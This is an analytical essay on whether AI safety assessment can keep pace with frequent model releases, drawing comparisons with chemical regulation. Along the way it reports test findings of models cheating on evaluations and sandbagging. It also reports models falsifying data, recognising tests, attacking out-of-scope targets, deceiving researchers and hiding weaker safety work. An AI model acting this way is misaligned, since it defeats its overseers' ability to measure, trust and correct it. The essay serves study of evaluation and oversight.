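*Model deprecations* lists the earliest date Anthropic may retire each of its current models. That date is one year after release for models whose release dates are well known. Counting back a year from each date gives 12 models released for general use between 5 February and 9 November 2026, an average of one every 25 days. Anthropic offered another four, in its Claude Mythos line, only to selected users.

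OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with six other numbered versions in between. That is a new version about every seven weeks, and some came in several sizes. Between 3 September and 17 November, OpenAI released at least eight language models, judging by its own announcements and the dates on endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long companies support their software.

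Google DeepMind was as quick that autumn. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Meta introduced two versions of Muse Wonder on 12 October and had added the cheaper Muse Ember by 9 November.

These are counts of model names, and a newly named model doesn't always pose new dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, gave them the same risk ratings as the July versions and kept the same safeguards. A cheaper, weaker version of a model already on sale probably needs less testing than a new flagship. Anthropic released a new version of Opus about every eight weeks, and that interval may be a fairer measure of how often an assessor has to start again.

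The counts also leave out modified open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the result, and people do this far too often for any institute to test each variant. Most variants probably differ little from the original and have few users, like the chemicals on EPA's inventory that hardly anyone makes. But retraining can remove a model's safeguards, so an assessment of the original doesn't always hold for its variants. The leading companies' own models are far fewer, and an assessor could hope to examine all of them.

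### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

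When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing models for severe dangers and choosing safeguards. In that reply, the spokesperson did not dispute the number of days. A former employee told Obsolete that even staff could not easily tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises.

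The newspaper report is not conclusive. It relied on people who saw only part of the process, and less time isn't necessarily worse if software now does what people used to do by hand. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day that later model was released, also describes very little time for testing. Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception by AI models, had three days. On two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Britain's AI Security Institute also had limited time and did not complete one set of tests, which would have had the model carry out long tasks by itself.

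Three days is far shorter than the five years and eight months EPA took to assess DINP, though a tester can run thousands of trials on a model in a day. The testers also had unusually good access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, received a version of GPT-6 Astra without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A tester without such a version may learn only that the model declined to answer, not what it could have done.

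METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent longer on a review of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. By mid-April, Anthropic had introduced two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The review did not go out of date as quickly as test scores would have, because findings about how a company supervises its agents should last longer than findings about one model.

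### What the testers could not establish

METR's main measure of ability is the "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of software tasks and then estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. When METR (2026) tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

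| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside assessment that relies on the developer's figures is less independent than it looks. ECHA similarly depends on the studies that companies choose to send.

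METR also disclosed that OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

More time would not have settled METR's largest doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves less, METR would want to know whether training has made it better behaved or just harder to catch. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't answer this because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

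Apollo had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it tested for three days. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in a further 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. But in about 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

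Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This is not necessarily reassuring, because the newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them and left this out of its reasoning.

The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited this more explicitly. The institute could not tell to what extent the model attacked these targets because it had worked out that they were fake. OpenAI released the model while the institute was still running experiments to find out.

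### Fast tests and slow ones

Automated benchmarks are the quickest kind of assessment. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has five hours to improve a smaller AI model, half the time allowed in the original version. Testers can run many such tests at once, so a whole set may take little longer than the slowest test.

Automation also makes very large tests possible. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company had it continue 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with software imitating the tools it would normally use. Another AI model then looked for misbehaviour and flagged 34 cases as serious, such as taking a password without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no cases in the highest category, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

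Even a test of this size can miss rare events. If such an action occurred once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing none in 54,218 would be:

(1 − 0.00001)⁵⁴²¹⁸ = 0.58, or 58 per cent

A test with too few tasks can miss a behavior that a model shows once in 100,000 tasks. If customers then gave the model 100 million tasks a day, the behavior would occur about 1,000 times a day. Similarly, a group of 50 rats can be too small to reveal a cancer that affects one animal in 100.

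Benchmarks also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking benchmark even at its lowest reasoning setting, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI suspects the score was inflated because the model had seen some old software flaws in training. The company dropped a biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out from a file setting that each question had a single right answer.

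Replacement tests take much longer to make than to run. For its new biology tests, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results and surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the thresholds. One test uses data from viruses and bacteria that researchers sequenced daily for 30 days. OpenAI can reuse these tests on its next model, but only until models score near the maximum or the answers leak.

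Quick results can also contain ordinary mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test incorrectly.

Expert testing takes longer, though AI can now do much of the work. OpenAI's security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Without that check, OpenAI might have reported a success against a weaker target than it intended. The model needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. It also broke into an operating system in under 12 hours.

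Trials with human participants are slower still. OpenAI's rating for biological danger depends on how much a model could help a novice create a known threat, and the company thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill. The most direct test would be to give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare their performance in a laboratory. Researchers would have to recruit and supervise the novices, and experiments with living cells can take weeks however fast the model is.

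For the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied mainly on four sets of written questions as a substitute. The model exceeded the danger threshold on three of them, although OpenAI thinks two of the sets may have become too easy to be useful. One result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The model answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, below the threshold of 48. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct answers, since the model might have known the answers, and the score rose to 54.

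OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological danger as a precaution and applied the matching safeguards, but said laboratory studies might later lead it to revise the rating. This is like restricting a chemical that fails a quick test until someone can test it more carefully.

However, the precaution did not cover the possibility that the model belonged under the next rating, "Critical". The model stayed below the thresholds for that rating on all four current tests, but OpenAI set those thresholds provisionally, based partly on its survey of the 14 experts. If they are too high, the model went on sale with weaker safeguards than it needed.

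Some effects appear only after people have used a model for months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but soon brought it back because some paying customers wanted more time to move work, such as generating creative ideas, off the older model. OpenAI (2026) says it then learned more about how people used GPT-4o from day to day. By then the model had been out for 15 months. Studies of how a model affects its users' work or mental health would also need months of use, and often a comparison with people who did not use it.

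A company can learn faster by monitoring the model while people use it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced software that checks the model's reasoning and actions in most of its products and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. Such monitoring starts on the day of release, so it doesn't lag behind the release. But it can miss problems, and it checks for harmful actions by the model rather than gradual effects on people.

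### When tests stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

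This is good evidence that short tests can stop a model even when its developer is in a hurry. OpenAI gave up a flagship product at a time when its rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The faults were also ones that a company can find in a few weeks of testing, so the case gives little reason to think that OpenAI would have caught a fault that appears only rarely or after months of use.

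In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because tests showed that the model was dangerously good at finding flaws in software. It used the delay to prepare, giving the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 Sol for similar reasons. It gave the model to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, began releasing it in ChatGPT on 9 July. OpenAI said that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and it planned to keep testing during the preview. R&D World mentions a government export-control directive in connection with the launch, so safety testing may not have been the only reason for the staged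 release. The preview added 13 days, which was enough time for more expert testing but not for a trial with human participants.

### How much of a model's life is left

A late result can still be useful if people go on using the model for long enough. A simple measure of this is the share of a model's service life that remains when the assessment is finished:

share left = 1 − (assessment time ÷ service life)

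If researchers begin a three-month study on the day a model is released and the developer replaces the model after four months, the results are available for only the last month of its use. If the study takes more than four months, the results arrive after the model has been replaced.

Service life can mean several things. A model may be its maker's best for only a few weeks but stay in a chat application for months. It usually stays available longest through the API, the interface other companies use to build it into their own products.

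According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, but kept it in the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT after about six months. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says GPT-5 will leave the API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. The Anthropic models released in 2025 that the company has since retired were available in its API for about 12 to 14 months.

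The table shows the share of service life left after assessments of different lengths, if each begins on the day of release:

| Model and period of service | 3 days | 4 weeks | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out (75 days) | 96% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT (119 days) | 97% | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT (190 days) | 98% | 85% | 53% | 0% |
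| Claude Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's API (365 days) | 99% | 92% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API (491 days) | 99% | 94% | 82% | 26% |

Automated benchmarks and expert tests that take a few days can therefore keep pace with even the fastest releases. A four-week review also finishes with most of a model's life remaining. A three-month trial with human participants would produce results only after a model like GPT-6 Astra was no longer the newest, though the results could still help businesses that use the model through the API. A one-year study of a model's effects nearly always finishes too late.

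The measure is approximate because it counts every day of a model's life equally. If more people use a model while it is new, a late result protects fewer of them than the table suggests. People also sometimes use a model before its public release. OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra before the company sold it, and OpenAI required the model to pass certain safety tests before staff could use it.

Open-weight models are an exception, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded. Even a slow study of such a model may be finished while many people still use it. But if the study finds a serious danger, the developer can't withdraw those copies.

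Developers can also cut a study short by retiring the model. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they are still studying or want to compare with newer ones. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which is not enough time for a three-month trial. Anthropic keeps the retired models' parameters and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

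Hiring more assessors would solve only part of the problem. At one new Anthropic model every 25 days, about four three-month studies running at once would cover them all. The number of chemicals EPA had to assess was never this manageable. But every result would still arrive three months after the release, because extra staff can't make cells grow faster or show any sooner how people will behave after a year of using a model.

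Slow studies would be more useful if their results also applied to the next model. Some probably do, such as findings about how people come to rely on chatbots in general. Results about a particular model's abilities or behaviour are less likely to carry over. In June 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and ten weeks later it judged GPT-6 Astra to be above that threshold. Irregular, a security company that tested both, found that Sol could solve 34 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges and Astra could solve 86. In Apollo's task, Sol falsified data 36 per cent of the time and Astra less than 1 per cent. An assessor who relied on Sol's results would have underestimated Astra's hacking ability and overestimated how often it falsified data.

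## How far are AI models like untested chemicals?

Several writers have compared AI to dangerous chemicals, but rarely because of testing backlogs. Most want companies to prove that their products are safe, or worry about harm that builds up slowly. A backlog is a separate problem, which can persist even when companies have to supply the data. REACH requires them to, and ECHA still has tens of thousands of dossiers to check.

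### The comparisons in print

*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020) offers a thought experiment based largely on REACH. Companies that make certain AI systems, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, would register them, test them by agreed methods and document the results. Dodds was especially interested in how chemical companies share test data and split the cost, and thought that makers of similar AI systems might do the same. The scheme suits a system with one known use, but a general-purpose model has thousands, so it would be much harder to say what a complete file should contain. Dodds discusses the burden of proof but not who would check the files or how long that would take.

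The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) predicts that some harms from AI will accumulate slowly, as those from PFAS did. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and PFAS spread into raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. An example from AI is hiring software that always ranks certain candidates a little lower, which does damage that no single decision reveals.

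The essay also discusses TSCA and IRIS, but as disputes over method rather than as backlogs. Its main lesson is that whoever chooses the default assumptions largely decides the result. In May 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. The author says the order cited no supporting evidence, and proposes keeping the scientific assessment of a risk separate from the decision to accept it, as the National Research Council recommended in 1983.

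*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched more systematically for federal agencies whose experience might be useful for regulating AI. It scored each agency on the number of restrictions in its rules, the share of its staff with doctorates, its fines on large companies, and how often its rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. EPA came first, with a combined score nearly twice that of the second-place Federal Reserve.

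This ranking is weak evidence about backlogs because EPA's three top-scoring regulations concern air pollution, not TSCA, and none of the measures tracks how many assessments an agency finishes. An agency could score well by requiring risk assessments that it then takes decades to complete. The researchers acknowledge that their method also picked out a rule on train horns at level crossings. They meant the list as a source of case studies and did not endorse any agency's approach.

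Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing the problem of a backlog in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare AI with air pollution because it can affect people who never choose to use it, such as patients whose wait in an emergency department depends on an algorithm. They point out that the most rigorous studies of AI's effects tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. But they mainly want better ways to study these effects, and do not ask how many assessments anyone could finish.

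### Where the likeness holds

AI developers, like chemical makers, know things about their products that regulators don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers keep secret much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. An outside laboratory that can buy DINP and repeat a rat study can't repeat the training of a leading AI model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

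Many chemical makers knew little about their own products because they had never tested them. Leading AI developers, by contrast, test their models heavily and publish many of the results. An AI regulator is therefore more likely to depend on tests that the company chose and ran than to have no data.

People also come to rely on both kinds of product before anyone has reviewed them properly. A small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to products in all three fields, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing it after release disrupts the businesses involved. EPA had the same difficulty when it proposed to ban asbestos from brakes for cars that engineers had designed around it.

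A business rarely keeps the same AI model for long, though, because developers often retire models after a year or so. The use of AI in general becomes entrenched, rather than any one model. Switching models may not remove a fault, since models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways. If the new model shares the fault, the switch would be like replacing one PFAS with another.

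The similarity is also strong when harm is slow or thinly spread, because companies have less reason to prevent it and victims have trouble showing what caused it. Parikh and colleagues compare most existing experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal. As an alternative, they outline a study of whether chatbots cause depression. Researchers would recruit teenagers with no previous diagnosis and track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs. They would have to account for the possibility that unhappy teenagers seek out chatbots and that chatbot use replaces other activities. Toxicologists face similar problems when they study workers exposed to formaldehyde, but a chatbot, unlike formaldehyde, would probably change during the study.

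Parikh and colleagues also warn against taking the comparison with pollution too far. AI can improve people's health as well as damage it, and moderate use might help someone whom heavy use would harm. Another limit is that developers' pre-release tests look mainly for abilities that could cause sudden, severe harm, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, and fifty years of experience with chemicals that cause harm slowly is a poor guide to those dangers.

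Open-weight models also resemble persistent chemicals in that no one can recall them. CFG's *Beyond the binary* warns that these models cannot be contained after release. PCBs are a close parallel, since EPA banned new production in 1979 but could not get the old PCBs out of the rivers. Models are worse in that anyone can copy them without limit at almost no cost. However, most users will move to newer models, whereas PCBs stay toxic. The people who keep an old model may still be the ones who want it for its dangerous abilities.

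### Where the likeness weakens

Far fewer companies are involved than in the chemical industry. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can also afford thorough tests more easily than a small chemical firm can afford a two-year rodent study.

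The queue could still grow. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed this threshold within a few years, and they urge the Commission to raise it or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models. The size of an AI backlog therefore depends partly on where the law sets the threshold, just as the size of EPA's backlog depends on which chemicals one counts.

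A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, whereas no regulator could remove DINP from the nation's floors that quickly. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week, was still working. Less than an hour later, Willison's access through Anthropic's API ended. Anthropic said the government had told it of a possible, and in the company's view narrow, way around the model's safeguards.

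A developer that keeps control of a model after release can withdraw it. This makes it less dangerous to release the model first and finish assessing it later, provided that someone notices the problem and the harm is reversible. Withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack it has already helped with. The developer can also alter the model after outside testers have finished with it.

Successive models from one developer usually share much of their design, so an assessor may be able to learn about a new model from an old one, much as EPA's ECOSAR software predicts an untested chemical's toxicity to fish from studies of similar chemicals.

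The European Commission's code allows something similar. A developer can skip independent outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase it. This could exempt a cheaper version of a flagship model but not a much more capable successor, so it saves the least work on the models that most need testing.

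One provision of the code resembles the grandfathering in the 1976 Act. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the safe reference without going through the code's full assessment. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but it is less likely to have such grounds if no one has examined the model closely. If the old model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

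### Findings that expire

EPA could base its 2025 evaluation of DINP on a 1997 rat study because a chemical's properties stay the same. Findings about chemicals do go out of date, as IRIS staff knew, but this happens because scientists learn more or companies find new uses for the chemicals.

A model's abilities can change after it is tested if its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or gives it more computing power for each answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retraining raised the models' rate of errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The retrained models still scored about as well on benchmarks as the original models, so an assessor who only reran the benchmarks would have missed the change.

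The software around a model, known as a scaffold, can also affect the results. It may split a task into parts and combine the model's answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports worse safety results with one scaffold of this type, possibly because developers train models to behave safely in the format that tests normally use. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not see the training data. According to the paper, neither the US standards agency's guidance nor the AI Act requires developers to repeat safety tests with different formats and scaffolds. Leading companies use scaffolds when they test for dangerous abilities, but not for the standard benchmarks of bias, truthfulness and flattery.

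Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, include expiry in a general rule for decisions about AI. An organisation should take a decision *D*, such as releasing a model, only if the evidence *E* gives it enough confidence that the decision is justified:

Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*)

The threshold τ is higher when a mistake would be worse, much as in Rudner's argument about drugs and belt buckles. Srivastava and Sah add that the evidence must still be current, so a decision justified in March may not be justified in June, even if no one has found anything wrong. They do not say how to measure confidence, so the rule is more useful as a reminder to check old evidence than as a calculation.

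Expiry lengthens a queue, because models that an office has already assessed join it again. If findings expire before the models go out of service, the yearly workload is:

assessments needed per year = models in service ÷ years for which a finding stays valid

Suppose developers release 12 models a year and keep each in service for a year, so about 12 are in use at any time. If each finding stays valid for as long as the model is in service, the office needs to do 12 assessments a year. If a finding stays valid for only three months, each model needs four assessments, and the office needs to do 48 a year.

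When developers reassess a model, the European code lets them reuse any earlier work that still applies. It calls for an updated report when further training, new tools or extra computing power materially change what a model can do. A developer's most capable models also need a new report at least every six months, unless they have not changed or the developer will release a more capable model within a month. At the current pace of releases, the six-month rule may seldom apply.

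Developers' own policies can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company zero for the frequency of its tests because it promised to test "on an ongoing basis" without naming an interval. The company also got zero for not explaining how its tests allowed for later improvements to a model. The paper suggested a safety margin for such improvements, which would work rather like the factor of 30 that EPA applied to DINP.

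### Models that recognise a test

A chemical has the same effect on a rat whether or not anyone is studying it, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Some models exploit loopholes in tests, and in experiments some have performed worse than they could, which researchers call "sandbagging".

How far this distorts a result depends on how many tests the model recognises. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise, then:

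observed rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, testers who run 1,000 trials should see about 10 cases. If the model recognises 40 per cent of the trials as tests and behaves well in those, they should see about 6, which would hardly change their conclusion. If it recognises 99 per cent, they will probably see none.

The share of tests that GPT-6 Astra recognises may be higher than Apollo's figure of 41 per cent, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest. Evaluators need tests that look more like real work, or evidence from real use.

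In other ways AI testers have an easier job than toxicologists. They can make exact copies of a model, run thousands of trials at once and sometimes read the model's reasoning. Toxicologists wait two years for the results of a cancer study, and their rats vary from one to the next. The AI testers' advantage is greatest when a model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Can AI do the assessing?

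Unlike a new chemical, a new AI model can speed up the testing of the next one. Testers already use automated systems to search for ways round a model's safeguards, and OpenAI used another model to check GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour. If testing speeds up as models improve, assessors might keep pace with frequent releases without hiring many more people.

IRIS is a reason not to expect AI to speed up assessments too much. Machine-learning software greatly reduced the time IRIS staff spent screening studies, but EPA's leaders could still delay the finished work. AI also can't shorten a year-long study of teenagers.

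Trusting an AI assessor without checking its work is also risky. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

A second AI model is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and the similarities between models from different developers suggest that they would share some mistakes. Testers could measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both models miss. People would still need to examine some of the cases that both models passed, because testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

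### How much each feature matters

The weights below are rough judgments of how much each feature affects a backlog of AI assessments, compared with the backlog in chemicals.

| Feature | Direction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Makers know more than regulators | Like chemicals | High, because outsiders can't rebuild a leading model |
| Use becomes entrenched before review | Like chemicals | Medium, because businesses depend on AI but often change models |
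| Harm is delayed or diffuse | Like chemicals | High for effects on users, low for hacking and weapons |
| No one can recall released weights | Like chemicals | High for open-weight models, none for hosted ones |
| Frontier developers are few | Easier than chemicals | High, unless the rules come to cover hundreds of models |
| Developers can change or withdraw hosted models | Easier than chemicals | High where harm is reversible, low where it isn't |
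| Successive models share much of their design | Easier than chemicals | Medium for cheaper versions, low for new flagships |
| AI can do some of the assessing | Easier than chemicals | Medium, because it saves labour but needs checking and can't shorten long studies |
| Findings expire as models change | Harder than chemicals | High, because finished assessments need repeating |
| Models may behave differently under test | Harder than chemicals | High if a model recognises nearly all tests, otherwise medium |

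## Which rules could keep AI assessment from falling behind?

As of December 2026, no US or EU law requires official approval before a developer releases a frontier AI model. A model can go on sale and stay on sale before anyone outside the company has finished assessing it, much as existing chemicals could under TSCA. Proposals to change this differ in who assesses the model and what happens to it in the meantime.

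### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need the office's approval to release one.

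The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. REACH also put an end date on its exemption for older products. But chemicals stay on sale for decades, whereas Anthropic has retired some of its 2025 models after little more than a year, so for models like these the extra time amounts to a permanent exemption. The deadline matters more for open-weight models, which people can go on using indefinitely.

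California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, as well as a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. No official has to review the report first, though the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Developers don't have to report on a model released before 2026 unless they substantially modify it.

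New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

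Congress has passed no comparable law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, and the White House's framework for testing hacking abilities is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

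| Rules | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Does release wait for the checker? | If the checker is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | The Commission's AI Office | No | The model stays on sale |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | No one before release; the attorney general can sue later | No | The model stays on sale |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | A new state office | No | The model stays on sale |
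| Federal testing and the White House accord | Developer and voluntary testers | Government testers and auditors | Only if the developer agrees | The developer can release the model anyway |

Companies can satisfy several of these laws with much the same paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both SB 53 and the AI Act.

Policymakers and AI companies still disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that federal safety rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points. The chemical industry backed the 2016 reform of TSCA partly to get a single national standard, and AI companies have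 the same reason to want a federal law. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national requirements and will support state bills until Congress acts.

### Approval before release

The strictest option is to keep a model off the market until a regulator approves it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why such systems combine required tests with the power to refuse approval. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect for its own purposes, so the company tests more. The company also expects to seek approval for future products, which gives it a reason to deal honestly with the regulator now.

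*Certified Safe* (2024) works out a scheme for AI based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs:

1. Before training a model above some threshold of computing power, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its safety and security measures.
2. While training goes on under supervision, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
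3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with conditions on its use and on later monitoring.

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. A regulator involved from the start of training could have its tests ready and its staff assigned before the model was finished, which should shorten the wait at the end.

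*Certified Safe* also sets out what could go wrong. A developer might use an unapproved model inside the company. No one has yet written a complete list of requirements for a safe release or developed reliable experiments to test each one. A threshold based on computing power may cover harmless models, and the paperwork could slow American companies down.

Carpenter and Ezell have similar doubts about approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs. Drug regulators can identify a molecule and know many of the harms it might cause, such as liver damage, whereas an AI regulator would have to look for harms that no one has thought of. They add that someone could steal an unreleased model, while a failed drug stays on the shelf. They conclude that the conditions for this kind of approval may not exist yet, although they could develop.

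EPA's experience with new chemicals suggests that requiring review before release would change which models AI developers submit. Companies now send EPA far fewer notices than before 2016, and AI developers might likewise skip minor versions and submit only their best models, which would shorten the queue. But most chemicals in EPA's queue are past their deadlines, and an AI office with too few staff could keep useful models waiting just as long.

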